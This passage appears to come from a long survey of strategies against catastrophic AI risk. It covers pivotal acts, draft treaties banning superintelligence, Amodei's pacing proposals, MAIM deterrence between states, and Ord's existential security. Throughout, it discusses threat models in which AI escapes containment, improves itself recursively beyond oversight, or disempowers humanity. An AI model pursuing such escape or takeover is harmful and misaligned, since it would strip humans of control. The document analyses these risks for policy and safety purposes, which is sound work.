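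In Bostrom's terms, this is close to a singleton with a single duty. Arbital lists a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case of a pivotal act, although whoever destroyed the chips would have to run something very similar. The copied researchers might avoid this problem because they could finish centuries of work before anyone else caught up, but somebody would still have to use their findings to protect the world from careless projects.

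### Is any safe system strong enough?

All of this would be less alarming if a weak AI could do the job, but Yudkowsky flatly denied that in "AGI Ruin": "There are no pivotal weak acts." Preventing every other group in the world from building AGI takes a great deal of power, and he argued that no AI with that much power would be weak enough to be safe for that reason alone. If humans could fully understand and check the AI's plan in advance, the AI would be a weaker planner than they are, and they probably wouldn't have needed it.

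Yudkowsky also didn't think that engineers could leave out the dangerous abilities. He expected the skills behind a pivotal act to carry over to harmful uses, just as training a system to drive red cars also teaches it to drive blue ones. He told Ngo that an AI that only proved mathematical theorems would interest him enormously if it could somehow save the world, but he didn't know of any theorem whose proof would do that.

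*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects the views of eight safety researchers at the company. They agreed that the acute risk period has to end, but most rejected the idea that a few people would end it with one sudden move. They were split on weak acts. Some agreed with Yudkowsky if the act had to be a single, drastic one, or had to prevent every other AGI. Others thought that narrow AI could help people cooperate well enough to end the danger, or that there might be an engineering solution that needed no powerful general agent. All eight came from one team, at a company that a pivotal act might shut down, but their answers still show that the claim depends heavily on what counts as an act.

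Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls the idea of a single decisive act misguided. Christiano is also an alignment researcher, and he agrees that AI could well disempower humanity permanently. But he expects AI to improve gradually, with earlier systems speeding up research, including alignment research, long before any system could overpower the world. Aligned systems could also demonstrate the danger convincingly and take up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow, so no single contribution would have to be decisive.

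A commenter on the LessWrong post compares this to a nuclear power plant, which is safe mostly because of many layers of protection and only occasionally because of a heroic fire crew. Another replies that AGI is too new for such comparisons to be very informative, and that no smooth process leads from the present to a good future unless somebody acts deliberately. The disagreement is partly about speed. Layers of protection have time to accumulate if AI systems improve over several years with plenty of visible failures, but not if one system goes from harmless to unstoppable in a few weeks. Yudkowsky's demand for a decisive act is much harder to reject in the second case.

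### Critch on what the intention does

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that no weak act exists but concludes that no single group should attempt a strong one. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch 2022) argues that planning such an act does harm long before anybody carries it out. If a laboratory intends to shut down all its competitors one day by hacking, sabotage or threats, other institutions will not want to work with it. It has to hire people willing to break into other people's property, and as it grows they will start to suspect one another of disloyalty. If the laboratory ever gets a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it at once, before a competitor can stop them.

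Competitors learn of the plan too, for instance when employees change jobs. They have reason to fear for their machines and even their physical safety, so they hurry to finish first and take more risks. States would probably react the same way, which would bring armies into the race the plan was meant to end. Christiano points out that a laboratory powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence.

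Critch also argues that the danger from rival projects doesn't imply that the first project must stop them itself. He grants that AGI could cause extinction, and that some project will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets the others continue. But before the first project has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it could show to neutral and influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate the rest. Critch objects to AI companies building emergency tools for shutting down runaway AI, but not to the tools themselves.

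In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch favors a pivotal process, in which many institutions bring about a pivotal outcome, meaning a change large enough to put humanity on a safer path. His example is an "AI immune system", with a far more secure internet and a network of devices that can physically disable equipment running rogue AI. Several states and companies would each design, build or install part of it. He admits that this would be very hard to coordinate, but thinks it safer than one laboratory doing everything, because the world would not change all at once.

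Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounds mild only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and who would control the weapons used against them. These questions are fair, because Critch's outcome involves as much standing enforcement as the destruction of the chips. The two differ in who holds the power. If five states each ran part of the system, none could easily use the whole system against its enemies, but any of them could leave a gap for its own AI project.

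The researcher John Wentworth doubted that demonstrations would persuade governments. He noted in 2022 that experiments that make viruses more dangerous had already produced frightening results, and the world had not banned them. He thought a group acting alone would have a far easier task. Critch objected that Wentworth was judging the act by itself and ignoring the fear that the intention would cause beforehand. Wentworth replied that aiming to act alone made success more likely by several orders of magnitude, even allowing for how others would react to the intention, but he gave no calculation to support this. Critch's predictions about laboratories are plausible but untested, since he says the successful ones had no such plans.

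Critch's approach has since gained more support. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a July 2026 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors. They want companies in several countries to develop superintelligence slowly under a verified deal and to be open about everything except the trained models. They concede that governments may not listen. MIRI now calls for an international treaty.

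### Who gave them the right?

A pivotal act would give a few engineers control over the future of eight billion people, at least for a while. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, responded to this objection in October 2022. He agreed that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, though he had little faith in committees. Since no such collaboration existed, he argued, the task fell to whoever was in a position to prevent the catastrophe.

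He also agreed that a small group must not decide how the future goes. It should stop the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral growth. He wrote that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent, and that the same is true of any society today. He was fairly optimistic that the group would hand over its power, because he thought anyone able to solve alignment would have to be unusually competent and sane. The researchers he knew also already took it for granted that they should not impose their own values.

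Soares's answer deals with well-meaning people who might be tempted to do too much. It offers much less protection against people who change their minds, or who lose control of the project to a general or an investor. Being good at alignment is weak evidence that someone is willing to give up power, and outsiders could neither check that willingness nor remove anyone. The group would also have to choose the process that takes over, which is itself a decision about the future. Goertzel's nanny at least had a deadline, though an arbitrary one. Soares sets none, so the people who stopped all the other projects would also decide when the danger had passed.

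## Treaties that ban superintelligence

A treaty could serve the same purpose as a pivotal act, but in public rather than in secret. Governments would agree to stop every project that might lead to superintelligence, and would rely on inspectors instead of the chip-destroying AI in Yudkowsky's example. The plan depends on rival states reaching an agreement and catching anyone who cheats. Nobody would have to build a powerful AI first, so it doesn't require one laboratory to solve alignment in time and then give up its power.

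*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft such a treaty, and it borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Interest grew in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a full treaty text with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They conceded that governments were not yet worried enough to sign it.

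### What the MIRI draft forbids

Each member state would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, not to let anyone under its jurisdiction do so, and not to permit work that makes material progress toward it. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

Inspectors couldn't apply this definition to a system that doesn't exist yet because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Their draft instead limits training runs by FLOP, the number of basic calculations a run uses, and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. It measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that cost about $30,000 in 2025.

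| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in declared, inspected facilities |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times as much training compute as the draft allows, and 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using existing models, since many are free to download and could not be recalled, but they could not retrain them heavily. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

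The limit on chips makes the limit on training harder to evade. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with half a million dollars' worth of undeclared chips could therefore train a small model but would find it impractical to train a banned one.

### Why the draft also limits research

Limits on computing alone would fail within a few years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year as algorithms improve. After four years, reaching the same ability would take 3^4 = 81 times less computing, so the sixteen chips that once needed two years to reach it would need nine days.

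The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train it on many scattered computers, advances in making AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. The technical body would class some of this research as prohibited, and members could not fund, publish or teach it. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain free. Scher and colleagues call research bans controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative here. Without a ban, they argue, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and inspectors might be unable to monitor them.

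A research ban that didn't fully stop research would only delay gains in efficiency. If it halved the pace of progress, so that efficiency grew by √3 ≈ 1.7 times a year, the 81-fold gain would take eight years instead of four. The technical body could lower the thresholds as efficiency improved, and in an emergency its head could lower them immediately for thirty days. But the drafters admit that a new kind of AI that needed far less computing could defeat the whole scheme.

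The draft also needs updating. In 2025 its drafters did not think existing AI could speed up AI research much, so they considered it enough to police training and let people run existing models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the safety nonprofit METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would also have to control how people run models, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. A treaty signed now would probably need those controls.

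### Finding hidden projects

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to gather its larger chip clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. Inspectors would then use cameras, power meters and repeat runs of declared work to monitor how the owners used the chips. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and could use only methods on an approved list. New chips would be fairly easy to track from the factory, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

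Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data center with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the chip speed the draft assumes, 1,000 hidden chips could reach the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days and perform about 30 times that much in a year.

The drafters reply that chips are only one clue to a secret project, which also needs skilled people. The leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and track where they work, and members would have to offer asylum to anyone who reported a violation. This seems a reasonable defense against a company or a small state. It is weaker against a large government that keeps its scientists on a military base, and the drafters say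 it is hard to predict how well the measures would work.

Members could also demand a surprise inspection, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection would need the consent of the treaty's executive council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country gather its own intelligence on the other.

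### Who would control the enforcers?

The same two states would appoint the head of the technical body and could amend the treaty without anyone else's vote. Scher and colleagues argue that the small council is flexible and reflects who leads in AI. Other countries could join the council later if the first two agreed.

Non-members could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they might still rent monitored chips in member countries. Any member could act against a state, inside or outside the treaty, that seemed to be working toward superintelligence. It would normally start with sanctions and use sabotage or military strikes only as a last resort. To prevent abuse by enforcers, the draft forbids using such actions to annex territory or change a regime, and it lets members challenge misuse. But the council that would judge whether an attack was justified decides by consensus,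 so it could not find the United States or China at fault without that country's agreement.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the power to track researchers and centralize chips. They mainly answer that the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That is a good argument against an unregulated race, but a weaker one for giving two governments a veto over everyone else. A country like Brazil or India might reasonably ask for better terms.

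A member could leave on 12 months' notice, twice what the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires. Before leaving, it would have to ship its large chip clusters abroad or destroy them, and the remaining members could still attack any AI project it pursued later. The drafters acknowledge that penalties did not stop North Korea's nuclear weapons program after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

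The ban has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a track record of several years and broadly agree that their methods work, misuse is under control, and a cautious project under worldwide monitoring is ready to proceed. They think this could take decades. The treaty's articles don't include these conditions, so the ban would last until the United States and China both decided to end it.

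### Two plans with more duties

According to MIRI's draft, a halt would help with other dangers, including war, misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power. The halt would give governments time to deal with these dangers, but the draft does not require them to do so. It also has no provisions on who owns space or on the welfare of digital minds.

*A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and others published in 2024, also starts with a ban on superintelligence, but for 20 years instead of indefinitely. It would also ban developers from building AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of the computer environment meant to contain it, and AI whose limits they cannot establish. These rules describe the danger more directly than a FLOP count does, and they would still apply if a small model became dangerous. But a developer may discover a forbidden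 ability only after training the model, which MIRI's drafters consider too late.

The first of these bans might also affect ordinary work at the leading companies, depending on how much help from AI counts as AI improving AI. A later phase of the plan calls for international institutions to prevent rivalry between states from undoing the controls. People would then develop powerful AI that they can control, and they would share its benefits. The plan therefore includes a duty to build such AI, while MIRI's draft mentions a joint project only as a possible condition for lifting the ban.

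In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants to "close the gates" to AGI as well as superintelligence. He defines AGI as a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He suggests capping training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. Unlike MIRI, he would also cap the speed at which anyone may run a model, at 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly what 100,000 H100s can do. That would directly limit the use of existing AI to speed up research, though only at the largest scale.

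Aguirre's other measures also cover AI short of superintelligence. Developers of the riskiest systems would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless, and weaker systems would face safety rules that tighten as the risk rises. He also wants companies to build AI tools that extend what people can do without replacing them. A firm whose medical AI injured patients could break Aguirre's rules while complying with MIRI's treaty.

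### Bans and speed limits in 2026

At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, the journalist Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. A year later, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison.

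The bill defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is close to MIRI's definition. The other covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI that only matches human performance this broadly is AGI, so the bill would ban AGI too. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill forbids. The objection is strong because today's best models already match experts at many kinds of work and the sponsors' summary has no numerical limit for doubtful cases.

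Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would bind only the United States, but it would also make a worldwide ban the aim of American foreign policy. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress but reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported it.

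Many more people have asked for measures milder than a ban. In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter urging the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Axios reports that the July essay by Kokotajlo and his co-authors proposes spreading the remaining development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

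Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get it first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He still wants laws that would slow the leading companies, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes his proposals. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Government or licensed testers could block a model's release and even its training, and a model that passed certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching gains in safety.

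Amodei's plan and MIRI's both make some training conditional on evidence of safety. MIRI's treaty bans large training runs until the whole field has shown that it can control superintelligence, while Amodei's laws allow them until a regulator finds a problem with a particular model. The choice between the plans depends largely on whether careful engineering and testing can make superintelligence safe. Amodei says they can, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he asserts this more than he argues for it.

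Amodei would also make companies wait before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, as an experiment that it may extend. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car and not just slow down a little. He supposes, optimistically, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models. Waits of 14 days would then add 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

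Others object to who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and questions whether the industry should police itself. The proposed laws would address part of this concern by giving governments the power to block training. Until a legislature passes them, Anthropic itself decides how long to wait.

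## Deterrence between states that build advanced AI

Unlike treaties and speed limits, a balance of threats can start without any agreement. If two great powers can each wreck the other's AI projects, and both know it, neither may dare to race for superintelligence.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which prepares training data. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to threaten one another's AI projects regardless of what anyone recommends, and they want governments to make this standoff as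 safe as possible.

### What MAIM has to prevent

One feared outcome is a lasting monopoly on power. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists might develop weapons that nobody could match, such as a missile defense good enough to make other countries' nuclear arsenals useless. Promises of restraint would not reassure its rivals. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark that Russia would take no comfort from an American pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

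The other feared outcome is that a state loses control of AI that improves itself. Both outcomes could come from what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors, with hardly any human oversight. A recursion that goes as planned might make a lead of a few months insurmountable, while one that goes wrong would leave nobody in control of the resulting AI. Either outcome would put rivals in mortal danger, so they have a reason to stop the project before either happens.

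Rival states might begin with spying and covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks, and strike the data centers as a last resort. A government that expects its project to be disabled has little reason to spend a fortune on it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is believable because advanced AI is now easy to sabotage. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that are too big and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few fragile links.

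MAIM's threat deters governments that might start a recursion, but not the AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that an AI outside human control may not respond to sanctions, legal liability or even force. MAIM can therefore make a loss of control less likely, but it offers no protection after one has happened.

### What states could still build

MAIM leaves states free to develop any AI that doesn't alarm their rivals. They could run chatbots, design drugs and automate factories, and Hendrycks and colleagues urge them to compete hard in using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. Unlike the MIRI treaty, MAIM sets no numerical limit on training, so a company could exceed the treaty's limit many times over as long as foreign governments didn't think it was about to give its own government a decisive advantage.

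This threshold depends on which government is watching as well as on what the company does. A government that has fallen two years behind may panic at a project that an equal competitor would ignore. The threshold has little to do with how a government treats its own people, so a dictatorship could use AI to watch every citizen without giving its rivals a reason to attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the standoff from becoming a war. States should tell one another which projects would provoke which responses, so that a government can back down before the attacks get worse. They should build data centers far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people. They should also help rivals distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary business, because a rival might otherwise attack a data center that only serves customers.

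### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

The threat of sabotage does little to deter a terrorist group that owns no data center. Such a group might need only a stolen model and a small laboratory to make a dangerous virus. The strategy's second pillar, nonproliferation, therefore aims to keep AI that could help with weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and criminals.

Under this proposal, governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track nuclear material, to prevent smuggling. Companies would protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They would also build models that refuse to help with weapons, and check the identity of customers who want access to risky knowledge. The United States and China could cooperate on all this even as rivals, since a plague would threaten both.

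Nonproliferation conflicts with deterrence in one respect, because security that keeps out criminals may also keep out a rival's spies and saboteurs. Delaney concludes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that people who favor MAIM may not want AI companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. The companies' security would have to stop criminals but not a superpower, even as the criminals acquired better AI.

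### How often the sabotage must work

Deterrence can fail even if rivals would stop most bids for dominance. Suppose a bid is worth 10 to a state if it succeeds and −1 if rivals stop it, while not bidding is worth 0. If rivals stop the bid with probability *p*, its expected value is 10(1 − *p*) − *p* = 10 − 11*p*, which is negative only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. If rivals stopped 80 percent of bids, a bid would still be worth 1.2 on average, so a government that chose by expected value would make one.

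To stop a bid, rivals must notice it and disable it in time. If each step succeeded 95 percent of the time, both would succeed only about 90 percent of the time, which is slightly too low. Critics of MAIM therefore focus on whether rivals can detect a project and reach it.

The numbers are invented, and other assumptions move the threshold a long way.

| Change to the example | Rivals must stop the bid with a probability above |
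|---|---|
| No change | 91% |
| Success is worth 100 | 99% |
| Being stopped costs 10 | 50% |
| A bid that rivals fail to stop has a one-in-three chance of ending in loss of control, which costs 10 | 77% |
| Holding back also costs 1 | 100% |

Fear of losing control of advanced AI helps deterrence by making it less attractive to win the race to build it, but only if leaders take the danger seriously. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research institute, object that a state that halts its AI program loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it. The state would then have nothing to lose by continuing, and only the certainty of failure would deter it.

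Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM need not make a state halt its whole program. It ties the threat of sabotage to especially risky methods, above all the recursion, and so pushes states toward safer ones. A state that gave up the risky methods would keep most of its AI industry, which answers the objection as RAND put it. However, a government that holds back may lose to a rival that cheats. If it suspects this will happen, and the prospect looks at least as bad as having its own bid stopped, sabotage that sometimes fails won't deter it from making the bid.

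States could also raise the penalty for defecting. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public agreement to make anyone who defects lose more than they gained. That would help a great deal against a state whose defection failed, but it is hard to see who could punish one that had succeeded. Manheim's partial answer is that the agreement would also show a future superintelligence what it ought to put right, which assumes that the superintelligence would care.

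MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because of the same difficulty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear standoff in which a first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*. Here *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is what the attacker loses just by trying. As retaliation becomes more certain or more destructive, the prize must be larger to justify a strike. In the paper's model of the AI race, by contrast, a leader who builds AGI and keeps control of it dominates everyone else and need not fear retaliation.

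Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They therefore think critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of MAD. But relying on prevention also means that rivals who act too late may have no second chance.

### Can rivals see a project in time?

Monitoring would rely heavily on chips, computing power and data centers, because they are hard to hide. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that these poorly indicate how close a country is to superintelligence, because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had cost much less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said it surprised them.

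A breakthrough might also happen faster than spies can report it. At least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced AI, some at several sites, and a foreign intelligence service would have to watch them all. Governments might spread false information about their own progress. Spies who can see a rival's progress can often steal its research too, which speeds up the race the spying was supposed to restrain.

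Arnold worries about false alarms as much as missed bids for dominance. A country might buy a huge number of chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, and its rival might mistake this for a bid. Such mistakes could be common even with excellent intelligence. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 large AI projects are real bids, and that a spy agency recognizes 95 percent of those but also mistakes 5 percent of the ordinary projects for bids. The agency would satisfy the 91 percent threshold and correctly identify 19 bids, but it would also raise 49 false alarms. About 72 percent of the warnings that could lead its government to attack would be wrong.

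Each side might strike first to avoid losing its own project, knowing that the other might attack by mistake. The RAND researchers feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections, which would make mistakes rarer. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that this is circular, because rivals can't credibly threaten a secret project until they know about it, and they may not know about it until inspectors arrive. He thinks states could avoid this problem by threatening something they can already see, such as a country's other industries, but that is closer to blackmail and more likely to start a war.

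### Can they reach it?

The RAND authors doubt that either superpower could carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their view that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit them all if the dangerous project sat in one or two giant data centers, but a project spread over many sites would be much harder to stop.

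Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually delay an AI project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restore one made before the sabotage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued at a slower pace. He admits that the sample is limited.

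In deterrence theory's terms, MAIM works mainly by denial, which means convincing a state that its bid will fail. If sabotage only delays the bid, rivals have to add punishment, for example by attacking targets that have nothing to do with AI. In the worked example, punishment would make being stopped worse for the state and lower the threshold. It would also make war more likely.

RAND researchers have since proposed making AI projects harder to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry more resilient, hoping to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also recommends dispersing and defending data centers and preparing society for AI-enabled attacks. In his view, MAIM reverses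 the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja would see a state that hardened its data centers and refused all inspections as preparing a bid for dominance. Whether they or Mazarr are right depends on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single moment that gives anyone total dominance. If so, protecting a data center is harmless and reassures all sides. But if recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead into dominance within months, a protected data center would be the ideal place to attempt it.

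### The dispute over red lines

Deterrence also requires the other side to know roughly what it must not do. Three of Abecassis's seven conditions for successful deterrence concern this red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly.

Hendrycks proposes making recursion a red line, for example when thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is about the latest point at which rivals could react. The red line also gives states room for "salami slicing", or advancing in steps each too small to justify an attack. METR's finding about Anthropic suggests that this is already a practical problem. There may be no single day on which a laboratory goes from getting a lot of help from AI to fully automated research.

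Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a threat can deter without being precise. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. If a state misjudges the threshold, a small act of sabotage can warn it before anyone takes more severe action.

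This shows that vague threats can work, but the comparison with cyberattacks is imperfect because everyone notices when a power grid fails, whereas rivals might not notice when the last human researcher stops checking an AI's work. More exact rules have a different problem. One participant interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explained that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger it stands for. Participants disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous AI research would be effective, and even supporters expected them to be hard to put into practice.

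Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers, which rivals could see far more easily. But a line there would prevent much of the AI development that MAIM is supposed to permit, and it would make deterrence similar to the MIRI treaty, which Abecassis later helped to write.

### How long could it last?

The American and Chinese governments took AI more seriously as a security problem in 2026. Gunitsky's *We're all going to die?* (2026) reports that in September China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja against critics who doubted that governments would see the stakes in time, though the minister warned about infrastructure, not world domination.

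Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which scheduled the next exchange for November. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the Chinese announcement calls the talks the "AI Dialogue". The channel could help keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The two governments could also use it to discuss red lines, but they would then have to tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage, which goes well beyond exchanging views on risks.

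Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to have much effect, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He thinks China will understand AI much better in the coming years, but that its establishment may still find speculation about such total dominance hard to accept. If China did expect to be left almost powerless, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The inputs are one researcher's guesses, but a six-month delay is a low bar for an order meant to keep the world safe.

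Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence by sabotage would hold for "some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify. The evidence supports little more than that. Sabotage deters best while advanced AI needs enormous data centers, and better algorithms are steadily reducing the computing power that a given ability requires. Each additional year also brings more chances for a false alarm, and more countries may start projects that need monitoring.

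A few years could still be very valuable if governments used them to develop inspections and researchers used them to work on alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states might eventually proceed to superintelligence through a slow recursion under international supervision, with an agreement to share the benefits. The states would need inspectors all sides trusted and a settlement no side wanted to break. Threats of sabotage can at most push them toward negotiating that settlement.

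## Existential security and the delay of irreversible choices: Ord and MacAskill

A settlement between the great powers might get the world through the first dangerous years of advanced AI. Toby Ord is also concerned with the period afterwards, because humanity could last for millions of years and would need to stay safe throughout. In *The Precipice* (2020), he proposes three phases. Humanity would first reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It would then begin the long reflection, taking its time to work out what sort of future it wants. It would wait until after this reflection to set about achieving its potential, for example by settling other stars.

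### Why low risk is not enough

A risk that is small in any one century becomes large over many centuries if it never goes away. If existential risk fell to 1 percent per century and stayed there, humanity's chance of surviving 100 centuries would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, and its chance of lasting that long again would be about two in a billion.

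The total risk over all future centuries stays small if the risk per century keeps falling. If it started at 1 percent and halved every century, the total would be about 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 percent. Ord's example is a slower decline, in which each century's risk is a tenth smaller than the last. Humanity would then have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. A constant risk would also be tolerable if it were small enough. One chance in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1 percent over a trillion years.

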